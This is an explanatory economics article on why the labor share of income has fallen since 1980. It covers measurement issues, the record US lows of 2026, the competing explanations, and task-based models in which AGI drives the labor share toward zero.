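# The falling labor share and the argument that AGI would push it toward zero

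## What the labor share is and how far it has fallen

The labor share is the fraction of an economy's income that workers receive as wages and benefits. For much of the twentieth century, many economists treated it as nearly constant. Since about 1980 it has fallen in most large economies, and US measures reached record lows in 2026. Some economists argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would push it further, toward zero. AGI here means AI that can do all economically valuable work, using robots where needed.

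### Labor, capital and profit

Suppose an economy sells $100 of output in a year. Workers receive $60. Machines, buildings and software cost $30, counting both wear and what their owners could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. The remaining $10 is profit. The labor share is then 60%, the capital share 30% and the profit share 10%.

National accounts do not separate the 30 dollars from the 10. Most firms own their machines and pay no rent on them, so accounting profit includes both the return on capital and whatever is left over. To divide the 40 dollars, an economist has to estimate what the capital costs. Many writers skip that step and call the whole 40 dollars the capital share.

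The markup is the ratio of a firm's price to the cost of making one more unit. In the example, each dollar of sales costs 90 cents to produce, so if costs rise in proportion to output, the markup is 100/90, or about 1.11. A higher markup lowers the labor share even when firms produce in the same way. If the markup rises to 1.25, costs fall to 80 cents per dollar of sales. Workers still get two thirds of costs, so the labor share falls from 60% to 53%.

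Technology works through a different number. Firms can often do a job with more workers or with more machines, and the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how readily they switch. It is the percentage rise in capital used per worker when wages rise one percent relative to the cost of capital. Cheaper capital has two opposite effects on the labor share, since firms pay less for each machine but use more machines per worker, and σ determines which effect wins. Go back to the first example, with the markup at 1.11, and let the cost of capital halve:

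- At σ = 1, firms use twice as much capital per worker. Their spending on it stays at 30 dollars for every 60 dollars of wages, and the labor share holds at 60%.
- At σ = 1.5, they use about 2.8 times as much. Spending on capital rises to 42 dollars for every 60 of wages, and the labor share falls to about 53%.
- At σ = 0.5, they use only 1.4 times as much. Spending on capital falls to 21 dollars, and the labor share rises to about 66%.

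Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, put the markup and the cost of capital into one equation:

labor share = (1/μ) × [1 − α^σ × (A/(μR))^(σ−1)]

Here μ is the markup, R is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year, A is the productivity of capital, and α is a constant for the weight of capital in production. When σ equals one, the term with A and R drops out and the share is (1 − α)/μ, so only a change in the markup can move it. When σ is above one, cheaper capital (a lower R) and more productive capital (a higher A) both reduce the share. Neither the wage nor technology that makes only workers more productive appears in the equation.

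### Why measures of the share differ

The definition is hard to apply because statistical agencies do not sort income into labor and capital the way economists do. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) lays out the US accounts for 2019. Gross domestic product (GDP) was about $21.5 trillion, and employees' pay and benefits were about $11.4 trillion, or 53% of GDP. But roughly $1.5 trillion of GDP was sales taxes, property taxes and similar taxes, net of subsidies, which are neither labor nor capital income. Another $1.6 trillion was the income of proprietors, the people who run unincorporated businesses. Excluding both items gives a labor share of 62%. Including proprietors' income, but still excluding the taxes, gives 57% if all of that income is treated as capital income and 65% if all of it is treated as pay.

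Self-employment income is hard to classify because it pays for both labor and capital. Karabarbounis gives the example of an Uber driver, whose receipts pay partly for driving and partly for the use of the car. One method assumes that proprietors earn the same hourly wage as employees and counts the rest of their income as capital income. The official US series, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), uses this method. The alternative assumes that proprietors' income splits between labor and capital in the same proportions as income elsewhere. Karabarbounis prefers the alternative because he argues that a business's production technique should not change when it incorporates, whereas people may well accept a lower hourly income for the other benefits of working for themselves.

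The government sector raises the measured labor share because national accountants assume that public buildings and equipment earn no net return. Housing lowers it because almost all of that sector's income is capital income. Much of this income is an estimate of the rent homeowners would have paid a landlord, which statisticians add to GDP even though no one pays it.

Measures of the labor share also differ in how they treat depreciation, the value that capital loses each year through wear and obsolescence. Gross measures include it in total income, while net measures subtract it on the argument that nobody can consume the worn-out part of a machine. Karabarbounis uses a gross measure because replacing worn-out capital uses up resources and because agencies can only estimate depreciation, which adds error to any net figure.

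Many researchers avoid several of these problems by looking only at corporations. This excludes government, most housing and, in the US accounts, proprietors, so researchers don't have to guess how to split proprietors' income between labor and capital. But it also leaves out much of the economy, since corporations produce about 60% of the world's output and between 50% and 60% of America's.

### From a constant to a decline

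In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called the stability of the labor share in Britain and the United States from the 1910s to the 1930s "a bit of a miracle." In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor listed a stable share among the basic facts of economic growth that any theory should reproduce. If the share stays constant while capital gets cheaper, the simplest explanation is that σ equals one, so economists built that assumption into their standard models.

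In 1958 Robert Solow wrote that the constancy of the labor share "may be an optical illusion". He asked what the share was supposed to be constant relative to, and did not find the national figure steadier than one would expect from averaging many industries whose shares moved independently.

Later data partly support both men. The table shows six measures of the US labor share, taken from Karabarbounis. The first four columns of numbers show the change in percentage points per decade, and the last shows the total change since 1946, as the median of four methods of fitting a trend.

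| Measure | 1929–45 | 1946–70 | 1971–95 | 1996–2022 | Total, 1946–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, proprietors' income split as elsewhere | +3.0 | −0.2 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −6.5 |
| Whole economy, proprietors at employees' hourly wage | −3.9 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −2.3 | −9.3 |
| Without housing | −0.1 | +0.3 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Without government | +3.8 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −8.4 |
| With a return on government capital | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −2.3 | −5.1 |
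| Corporations only | −3.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.3 | −7.2 |

Most of these measures barely moved in the quarter century after World War II, when Kaldor was writing. Before 1945, they moved in different directions. After 1995, all six fell, each faster than in any earlier postwar period. Pooling measures and methods, Karabarbounis estimates that the US labor share has fallen about 7 percentage points since 1946, but only about 5 since 1929.

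### The fall around the world

Karabarbounis and Neiman did much to establish that the decline was global. They compiled corporate accounts from national sources, the United Nations and the OECD, and kept the 59 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012. Weighting countries by the size of their corporate sectors, they found that labor's share of corporate income fell from about 64% to about 59%. The share fell in 42 of the 59 countries, and in 37 of the 46 with a statistically significant trend. It fell significantly in all of the eight largest economies except the United Kingdom. Within the United States, it fell in 34 states.

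Manufacturing typically pays out more of its income to labor than finance and business services do, so a shift from factories to offices could lower the national labor share even if no industry's share fell. Karabarbounis and Neiman tested this by dividing each country's change into a part from shifts between industries and a part from changes within them. Changes within industries accounted for more than 90% of the fall when they used ten broad industries, and about 85% when they used 23 narrower ones. The broad categories evidently conceal some shifts between industries, but not enough to alter the result. In the US, the share fell in 16 of 20 industries between 1987 and 2021, by almost 12 points in manufacturing and 14 in wholesale trade, and Karabarbounis attributes roughly all of the national decline to changes within industries. Neither analysis can distinguish a change in the typical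 firm in an industry from a shift in sales toward firms that pay out less to labor, a distinction that matters for the causes.

Karabarbounis's update covers the whole economy instead of just corporations and runs to 2019. In the 27 countries with data since 1980, which produce about half of world GDP, the labor share fell by an average of about 6 percentage points, with larger economies weighted more heavily. It fell in thirteen of the sixteen largest economies, all but Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom. The wider sample of 57 countries, which covers 85% of world GDP, begins only in 1995, so the evidence for the first fifteen years comes from a smaller set of countries. In the wider sample, the share fell by 2.6 points, a somewhat slower rate, and it rose in at least a quarter of the countries.

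### Where the US figures stand in 2026

News reports in 2026 quoted two American labor share series whose levels are not comparable. The one from the Bureau of Labor Statistics covers nonfarm business, about 76% of GDP. It leaves out general government, nonprofit institutions and owner-occupied housing, and it counts an estimate of what proprietors earn for their work as labor income. In September the bureau reported that the labor share on this measure was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

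The labor share had been falling for some time. Fortune (2026) reported an earlier record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, compared with an average of 55.6% for the decade so far. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000 and 53.7% for the first quarter of 2026. The ten-point drop is approximate because the bureau revises its data and the figure for 2000 comes from a page it published in 2017.

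Revisions also matter for the latest quarters. The November update of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) gives the share as an index, with 2017 set at 100. The index was 93.7 in the third quarter of 2026, down from 94.4 in the second and 95.3 a year earlier. The fall over the year was 1.6 percent, or a little under one percentage point of income. Between the first and second quarters the index fell 1.2 percent, while the percentages from the summer had implied a fall of 1.7 percent, so the second quarter now looks less extreme than it did in September. The share fell again in the third quarter, but the index doesn't show whether it was below 52.8%.

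The other series divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the sum of all incomes earned in producing the country's output, which in theory equals GDP. The ratio was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data cited in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The full year was on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees received less than half. The numerator leaves out what the self-employed earn from their work, and the denominator includes taxes on production and the imputed rent of homeowners. These definitions explain part of the gap from the bureau's figure, so the ratio is better compared with its own past. In 2019, employees' compensation divided by GDP, a nearly identical ratio, was 53%.

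The labor share can fall even when pay rises, if other incomes grow faster. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, however, hourly compensation in US nonfarm business fell 0.1% after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.2%. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 17.8% over the same period. Profits vary a lot from year to year, so a run of strong quarters can lower the labor share for a while and is weak evidence about the long-term trend.

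### How much of the fall is an accounting effect

The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the US corporate labor share to owners' pay that now appears as profit. American tax law lets many companies pass their profits to their owners, who then pay personal income tax on them. A doctor who owns a company like this can take as profit much of the income she would once have drawn as salary. The measured labor share then falls, even though she does the same work for the same money. This is a problem for research that uses corporate data, because researchers chose the corporate sector to avoid guessing how much of an owner's income is pay. Still, about two thirds of the corporate decline needs a different explanation.

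Dongya Koh and co-authors go further and attribute the whole US decline to a change in how statisticians treat spending on intellectual property, such as software and research. US statisticians used to subtract this spending from a firm's income as a running cost, like electricity, but now they count it as an investment and don't subtract it. Suppose a firm has 100 dollars of income after subtracting 10 dollars for software, and pays its workers 60. Its labor share is 60%. Under the new treatment, its income is 110 dollars, the extra 10 belong to the owners, and the labor share is 54.5%. Since firms spend far more on software and research than they used to, the change lowers the share more in recent years than in early ones. Karabarbounis defends the new treatment. He argues that software bought this year brings its owners returns in later years, as a machine does, so the income it generates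 is capital income. If he is right, the older accounts overstated the labor share by leaving out income that owners had put back into their firms.

Matthew Rognlie's objection concerns depreciation and housing. Software and computers lose their value quickly, so as firms buy more of them, depreciation takes up more of gross income and the gross labor share falls, even if the owners are no better off. Rising rents can also lower the share, with no change in how firms use workers. As a rough check using the table above, excluding housing reduces the US decline since 1946 from 6.5 points to 4.5. But housing cannot account for the decline since 1996, because the share has fallen slightly faster without housing than with it, and the steepest fall has been among corporations.

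Karabarbounis replies more generally that the fall is too widespread for such explanations. Countries as different as India and the United States, or Korea and France, are unlikely to have had the same changes in housing, government and mix of industries. This is persuasive against explanations of the worldwide trend that depend on the American tax code. It is weaker against the points about software and depreciation, which could lower the measured share in many countries at once, because firms in many countries bought more software and computers over the same decades and international accounting rules also count software as investment. But a worldwide move toward software also changes how firms produce things, and to that extent the explanation is as much about technology as about accounting.

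## Why the labor share fell: cheaper capital goods, market power and superstar firms

Economists have proposed many causes for the fall, and most of them fit into one equation. Karabarbounis adds a term to the formula given earlier, θ (theta), for the power of employers over wages:

labor share = (1/(μθ)) × [1 − α^σ × (A/(μR))^(σ−1)]

θ is the revenue that one more worker brings in, divided by the wage. In a fully competitive labor market it equals one. If a worker brings in 22 dollars an hour and earns 20 because there are few other employers nearby, θ is 1.1. The markup μ appears twice because firms choose between workers and machines by comparing the cost of capital with their own marginal cost, which is the price divided by μ.

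| Symbol | Meaning | Change that lowers the labor share | Values of σ for which this holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Yearly cost of using a unit of capital | Fall | Above one |
| A | Productivity of capital | Rise | Above one |
| α | Weight of capital in production | Rise | Any |
| μ | Markup | Rise | Any plausible value |
| θ | Employers' wage-setting power | Rise | Any |

A rise in α can represent automation, in which machines take over tasks that only workers could do before. The hardest term to test is A, because nobody observes it directly. The same fall in the labor share could result from a rise in A if σ is above one, or from a drop in A if σ is below one. R is easier to test because statisticians record the prices of machines and software.

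### Cheaper capital goods

The yearly cost of using a machine includes wear, forgone interest, taxes and any loss of resale value. Most of that cost rises and falls with the purchase price. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that the relative price of investment goods fell by only about 2% per decade from 1950 to 1980 and much faster afterwards. They put the total drop since 1975 at about 25%.

Many things have changed since 1980, so the fact that investment prices and the labor share fell together proves little. Karabarbounis and Neiman therefore compared countries. They calculated the long-run trend in both series for up to 58 countries and estimated this relationship:

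[labor share/(1 − labor share)] × % change in labor share = γ + (σ − 1) × % change in relative price

The constant γ absorbs changes common to all countries, so the global fall in the labor share cannot by itself produce the result. If investment goods had become cheaper and the labor share had fallen everywhere, but the sizes of the two changes were unrelated, the estimate of σ would have been one. In fact, the labor share fell more in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. The preferred estimate of σ is 1.25, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.38, and five other combinations of data gave estimates from 1.17 to 1.49.

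To see how much of the global fall this explains, leave out γ and rearrange the equation, using an initial labor share of 64%:

change in labor share ≈ (σ − 1) × price change × (1 − labor share) = 0.25 × (−0.25) × 0.36 ≈ −0.023

Cheaper capital goods explain about 2.3 of the 5 percentage points by which the global corporate labor share fell, or 2.6 points in the full model of the economy. Both estimates are roughly half of the decline.

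The estimate would be too high if something else that lowers the labor share had moved with investment prices, so Karabarbounis and Neiman checked several candidates. Allowing for changes in markups left σ about the same. Allowing for faster growth of A in countries with larger price falls reduced it from 1.25 to 1.20, and separating skilled from unskilled workers gave an average of 1.26.

### The dispute over σ

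Most earlier estimates of σ are below one. Karabarbounis cites a survey by Robert Chirinko that puts it around 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimates of between 0.3 and 0.7 for individual American plants. With σ at 0.5, the same drop in prices would have raised the labor share by 4.5 points instead of lowering it.

The cross-country result also depends on using corporate labor shares. When Karabarbounis and Neiman used labor shares for whole economies instead, the relationship was no longer statistically significant, and they could not rule out a σ of one. They argue that corporate shares are better measured and easier to compare across countries, a reasonable preference given the trouble with proprietors' income.

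Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, object to using investment prices as a stand-in for R, because the cost of capital also depends on interest rates, which standard growth theory ties to consumption growth. When machines become cheaper, households raise their consumption gradually and its growth slows over time, so R keeps falling after machine prices level off. An economist who looks only at prices late in this process sees a small price change alongside a continuing fall in the labor share, and overestimates σ. Once Glover and Short included consumption growth, their average estimate was 0.973, which they could not distinguish from one. At that value, cheaper capital goods would have raised the labor share by about 0.2 points. They note, however, that the omission pushes estimates further from one, whether the true value is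 above or below it. It can exaggerate a σ that is already above one but cannot turn a true value below one into an estimate above it, so it explains only part of the gap between the two studies.

The timing is also a problem. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, point out that investment goods also became cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, when the labor share was stable. Hubmer (2018), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, argues that economic growth by itself raises the labor share, because richer American households spend more of their budgets on labor-intensive goods and services. In Hubmer's model, this effect offset the substitution of machines for workers until the early 1980s. Then the fall in equipment prices sped up from about 3% a year to about 6%, and substitution became the larger effect. Hubmer also estimates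 that σ is above one, based on labor shares having fallen most for American goods whose producers relied most on equipment as opposed to buildings. Controlling for markups barely changed the estimate. Grossman and Oberfield reply that Hubmer assumes equipment and buildings combine into a single kind of capital before they combine with labor, and that other plausible arrangements would allow σ to be below one.

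Karabarbounis's main defense of a high σ is that estimates for single plants miss much of the substitution in an economy. Suppose one firm uses only workers and another uses only machines, and each has half of an industry's sales. Neither firm can substitute between workers and machines, so σ is zero in both. Now the machine-based firm becomes twice as productive and halves its price. If customers respond by spending twice as much there as at its rival, the industry's labor share falls from 50% to 33%, as if σ were two. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), in *Trends in Factor Shares*, say that their estimate includes such shifts between firms, so it is compatible with stable or even rising labor shares at most firms.

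The example shows that the economy-wide σ could be above one even if estimates for plants are low, but it doesn't show that it is. Oberfield and Raval allowed for shifts between plants when they scaled up their estimates to American manufacturing, and still found a value well below one. Karabarbounis distrusts their method because it relies on differences in wages, which tend to move with workers' productivity. Neither side has a clean measurement of σ, and cheaper capital goods explain half of the fall in the labor share only if σ is about 1.25.

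### Superstar firms

The labor share can also fall when sales shift toward firms that pay a smaller share of their income to workers. Suppose ordinary firms in an industry pay workers 70% of their income and a superstar firm pays 50%. If the superstar's share of the industry's income grows from 20% to 50%, the industry's labor share falls from 66% to 60%, even though no firm has changed the share it pays to workers.

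Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2017), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, argue that this is largely what happened. Globalization or new technology may have made it easier for the most productive firms to win customers, and these firms have low labor shares. In their model, large firms have low labor shares because their customers are less sensitive to price, which lets them charge higher markups. Their account predicts that most of the fall came from sales shifting between firms, with little change in the average firm's labor share, and that the shifts were largest in industries where sales became most concentrated. Autor and colleagues found support for these predictions in firm-level records from the US Economic Census since 1982, and saw similar patterns abroad. Grossman and Oberfield add that productivity and patents grew faster in the industries that became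 more concentrated, which fits better with successful firms expanding than with monopolists who had little reason to improve.

Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent, whose work Grossman and Oberfield review, found that the labor share of the median US manufacturing plant rose between 1967 and 2012, while production moved to plants with low labor shares. The labor shares of those plants fell as they grew, rather than staying constant at a low level, and this combination of growth and falling shares accounts for the whole decline in manufacturing's labor share. A theory of superstar firms therefore has to explain both why a firm gains customers and why its labor share falls as it does.

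Information technology is one possible cause, since large firms gain more from using computers to coordinate many sites. A model of France by Danial Lashkari and co-authors suggests that cheaper computing moved sales toward large firms with low labor shares between 1995 and 2007. But in the model it also raised the labor share within firms, so on net it did not lower the overall share.

### Markups and profits

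De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated markups from the accounts of American firms. They calculated each firm's markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost, by taking the percentage rise in output from using 1% more variable inputs, such as materials and production labor, and dividing it by the share of revenue spent on those inputs. If output rises by 0.85% and the firm spends 70% of its revenue on these inputs, the markup is 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21. If spending then drops to 53% of revenue, the markup rises to about 1.6. The average markup rose by almost exactly this much, from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016, while the median firm's markup did not change. The average rose because firms with high markups raised them further and gained a larger share of sales. These are partly the same firms that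 Autor and colleagues describe.

Few critics accept that markups rose this much. Karabarbounis repeats an arithmetic argument by Susanto Basu. If costs rise in proportion to output, the profit share is 1 − 1/μ, where μ is the markup, so these estimates imply that profits went from 17% to 38% of income. With a labor share of about 60%, almost nothing would be left to pay for machines, buildings and software. These figures can be reconciled only if firms' fixed costs have grown enormously, and there is little evidence that they have.

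The accounting data may explain the overestimate. The cost measure leaves out much of what firms spend on marketing and management, and firms have moved spending into those categories. James Traina included them and found a much smaller rise in markups. Weighting firms by their costs instead of their sales also reduces the estimated rise. Karabarbounis still believes that markups have increased, but by less than estimated. De Loecker and Eeckhout, in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, maintain that markups have risen in the United States and around the world.

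Simcha Barkai estimated firms' capital costs by multiplying the value of their capital by a required return, based on corporate debt and equity and on depreciation. He counted the income left after labor and capital costs as profit. According to Grossman and Oberfield, he found that the capital share of US corporate income fell by 22% between 1984 and 2014, while the profit share rose by 13.5 percentage points. This implies that the average markup rose from 2% to 19%.

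Much of Barkai's result comes from the fall in interest rates since the early 1980s, which lowers his estimate of the cost of capital. Karabarbounis and Neiman later objected that the same method puts the profit share higher before interest rates spiked than it is now. If that were right, market power would have collapsed and then recovered within a few decades. More plausibly, market interest rates are a poor guide to what capital costs firms, or some of the measured profit is a return on investments missing from the accounts.

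Even so, economists can use the capital share to test the two explanations against each other. If markups alone had risen, with σ at one, labor and capital would both have lost the same percentage of their income. In the earlier 100-dollar example, the higher markup that cut labor's 60 dollars to about 53 would also cut capital's 30 to about 27. If cheaper capital were the only cause, the capital share would instead have risen by as much as the labor share fell.

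Karabarbounis and Neiman found almost no relationship across countries between trends in the labor share and trends in the capital share. If rising markups alone had caused the fall in the labor share, the two shares would have seen changes of equal size. But the capital share did not generally rise either, so they attribute about half of the global fall to rising markups. This corresponds to an increase in markups of only about 6 percentage points over four decades. The estimate is vulnerable because they had to infer the capital share from investment spending. If firms invest heavily in things that statisticians do not record, the method counts some of the return on capital as profit.

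### Concentration, market power and welfare

Rising concentration is poor evidence of rising markups. In the example of the worker-based and machine-based firms, sales became more concentrated even though both firms charged only what their goods cost to make. Tougher competition can even raise concentration. When customers can compare products more easily, weak firms close and the survivors have to cut their margins.

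The result also depends on how a market is defined. Grossman and Oberfield cite research that groups together products that customers see as substitutes and finds that US concentration has fallen since 1994. Other work finds that national chains have grown while many local markets have become less concentrated, because a chain that opens a branch in a town competes with the shops already there.

The cause matters because the same fall in the labor share can accompany very different changes in living standards. Karabarbounis and Neiman used their model to compare two economies whose labor shares fall equally. Welfare rises a lot if the cause is cheaper investment goods, because people can afford far more, but falls modestly if the cause is higher markups, because firms produce less than they could. But the model has only one representative household, so it cannot show what happens to people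 who live on wages and own little capital. Higher markups are also not always a pure loss, since some firms need them to recover what they spent on software and research.

### Employers, unions and imports

If employers had gained power over wages, θ would have risen and the labor share would have fallen at any value of σ. Employers clearly have some power over wages. Hospital mergers, for instance, have slowed wage growth for skilled staff. But most studies that Grossman and Oberfield review find that local labor markets in the US have become less concentrated over recent decades, so it is hard to attribute the fall in the labor share to employers facing fewer rivals.

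Weaker unions may also have lowered pay. Union membership in the American private sector fell from about a third of workers in the 1950s to 6% in 2019. Henry Farber and co-authors found that states with higher membership had higher labor shares, including when membership rose because of federal laws and wartime policy in the 1930s and 1940s. Weaker unions explain the global trend less well. Karabarbounis notes that the labor share also fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where collective bargaining has remained widespread.

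The union explanation can also conflict with the one based on cheaper capital. If unions raise wages but let firms decide how many people to hire, they increase the labor share only when σ is below one. When σ is one or higher, firms replace enough workers with machines that the share stays the same or falls. But cheaper capital goods lower the share only when σ is above one.

Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin studied offshoring by measuring how much more each American industry would have to produce to replace imports. Industries where this figure rose most between 1993 and 2010 tended to have larger falls in their labor share. But the comparison groups imports from low-wage countries with all other imports, and firms may import more because of changes at home that also affect wages. Autor and colleagues found that the labor share didn't fall more in manufacturing industries that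 were more exposed to imports from China. Offshoring from rich countries to poor ones also doesn't easily explain why the labor share fell in China, India and Mexico.

### Why the explanations add up to too much

Grossman and Oberfield estimate that the causes proposed in the literature, added together, would explain three or four times the actual fall in the labor share. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute half of the fall to cheaper capital goods. Barkai argues that rising concentration explains most of it, and Glover and Short attribute 59% of the US decline since 1980 to an aging workforce.

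These explanations involve some double counting. Cheaper computers may lead firms to replace workers, help the largest firms grow and allow those firms to charge higher markups. Researchers who study each step separately can count one cause three times. Grossman and Oberfield suggest that technology and market power may well both be responsible. They also suspect that economists trying to explain the fall leave out ideas that would predict a rise in the labor share.

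Comparisons between industries or firms also miss changes in wages across the whole economy. Suppose σ is below one and a new technology makes workers twice as productive. If a single industry adopts it, that industry needs fewer workers for its output, but the wage it pays is set in the wider labor market, so its labor share falls. If every industry adopts it, wages eventually double too, and the national labor share returns to its original level. A comparison of industries during the change would show a strong negative effect on the labor share that does not exist for the economy as a whole.

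Grossman and Oberfield raise this objection to a study by David Autor and Anna Salomons, who attributed a fall of about 7 percentage points in 19 countries between 1970 and 2007 to automation. The objection applies less to Karabarbounis and Neiman's main estimate, because they compare whole countries, where wages have had time to adjust.

### AI and the record lows of 2025 and 2026

Most of the US decline came before the recent AI boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measure fell sharply after 2000 and leveled off in the 2010s. AI could therefore explain at most the last few of the roughly ten points lost since 2000.

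Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, doubts that AI explains even those. In an interview reported in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), he attributed the productivity gains behind the record mainly to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending, and cautious hiring after companies overhired following the pandemic. He thinks AI has so far mostly added to the concentration of income in a few firms. This is one forecaster's judgment, and he did not estimate how much AI contributed to the gains.

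Spending on AI equipment has risen sharply, but it need not lower the labor share immediately. Net imports of large computers, including AI servers, rose from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023 to an annual rate of about $450 billion in mid-2026. Buying an imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount, and imports are subtracted from GDP, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged. The server affects the labor share once it earns income for its owner or changes how many people firms hire and what they pay them. To measure that effect, economists could compare firms or industries that use AI heavily with those that do not, but they would also have to work out how AI had changed wages in the rest of the economy.

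## The case that AGI would push the labor share toward zero

On the whole-economy measure closest to the official one, Karabarbounis found that the US labor share fell by 2.3 percentage points per decade between 1996 and 2022. At that rate, a share of 52.8% would take about 230 years to reach zero. At 3.3 points per decade, the pace among corporations, it would take 160 years. The argument about AGI therefore depends on a break from this trend. It holds that AGI would change how machines and workers combine in production, and that the share would then fall much faster and further.

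### How much capital it would take

Suppose first that σ stays the same and machines simply become cheaper and better. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, work with the standard production function, in which σ is constant. It implies this rule for the split of income:

capital income / labor income = c × (effective capital per worker)^((σ−1)/σ)

Here c is a constant, and effective capital counts machines by what they can do, so a machine that works twice as fast counts as two. Leaving profit aside, a labor share of 60% means a ratio of 40/60, or about 0.67. At a labor share of 10%, the ratio is 90/10, or 9, which is 13.5 times as high. The table shows how much effective capital per worker must rise to reach that ratio, and how long that takes at 2% growth a year.

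| σ | Required rise in effective capital per worker | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | About 450,000-fold | 660 |
| 2 | About 180-fold | 260 |
| 5 | About 26-fold | 160 |
| Perfect substitutes | 13.5-fold | 130 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 1.25, as Karabarbounis and Neiman estimate, the labor share would in practice never fall to 10%. If σ is below one, more capital would raise the labor share. If σ is 5, the capital growth needed to reach 10% is plausible, but it would still take 160 years at an ordinary pace. For the share to approach zero within a few decades, machines would have to become much better substitutes for workers and capital would have to grow much faster.

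Most machines today need people to run them, which limits how much additional capital can raise output without more workers. A workshop with more hammers than workers gains little from another hammer but a lot from another worker. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, that this is why accumulating capital has historically raised wages and lowered the return on capital. AGI could plausibly remove this limit by making robots that can use the hammers, and capital could then keep adding to output however few people there were.

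Trammell and Patel believe that σ has been below one in the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and also argue from growth rates. If machines could already expand output without more workers, each improvement in technology would have permanently sped up growth, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for a long time. Their case for a labor share near zero therefore doesn't depend on the disputed estimate of 1.25, and it would hold even if cheaper capital had so far raised the labor share.

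### Production as a set of tasks

A single value of σ does not show how the change would happen, so economists who study automation usually break production into tasks. People can do all the tasks, machines can do some of them, and automation shrinks the set that only people can do. A machine can fully replace a worker within an automated task, but the tasks themselves are poor substitutes for each other. A hospital, for example, cannot make up for missing nurses with faster billing.

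Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by the amount of compute a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more and more complex tasks. For a given level of automation, their model implies:

capital income / labor income = (K/L)^((s−1)/s) × (Φ/(1−Φ))^(1/s)

K is capital, L is labor, Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and Suh assume that s is below one, in which case more capital raises the labor share and more automation lowers it. The next table shows the model's results when s is 0.5 and there are ten units of capital per worker, with each unit able to do one worker's job in an automated task.

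| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 75% | 8.4 | 4.4 | 53% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise at first because machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, where they are scarce. Later there are too many people for the few tasks left. Once machines can do about 91% of tasks, some people have to do tasks that machines can also do, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. Capital and labor are then perfect substitutes at the margin, even though the tasks are as hard to substitute for one another as before.

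Full automation alone leaves workers with 9% of income, because they supply one eleventh of the economy's productive capacity. Their share goes toward zero only if capital keeps growing. With 1,000 units of capital per worker, it would be 0.1%.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

The table holds capital fixed, but automation raises the return on capital and so encourages people to build more of it. That makes labor scarce again and pushes wages up. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation. They first consider a world in which some tasks always remain too complex for machines, although ever fewer. With the parameter values from their simulations, capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run, and the result depends on what fraction of the remaining human tasks machines take over each year:

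| Remaining human tasks automated per year | Wages in the long run | Labor share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 9% | Grow as fast as output | Settles above zero |
| 9% to 18% | Grow, but more slowly than output | Tends to zero |
| More than 18% | Fall to what a unit of capital earns, then stagnate | Tends to zero |

The March 2024 version of the paper gives the limit of the labor share in the middle case as one. That must be a slip, because output grows faster than wages in the same proposition. If machines take over 12% of the remaining tasks each year, for example, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%. Workers in that economy would get rich quickly while their share of income fell toward zero.

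The outlook for wages is worse if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, which Korinek and Suh consider possible because the brain's computing capacity is finite. Machines would then eventually automate every task, and wages would fall to the return on capital however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation after 5 years and after 20, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In the slower case, wages rise a little before they collapse. In the faster one, they collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages also collapse in this case, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

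### Restrepo's argument that the share tends to zero

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a labor share of zero with fewer assumptions about how tasks combine. His two main assumptions are that compute can do every kind of work people do, although some kinds may need an enormous amount of it, and that the stock of compute keeps growing without limit. For physical work, compute means a bundle of computing and energy that also runs machines. His assumption that enough extra compute could make up for the "human touch" of a therapist is contestable.

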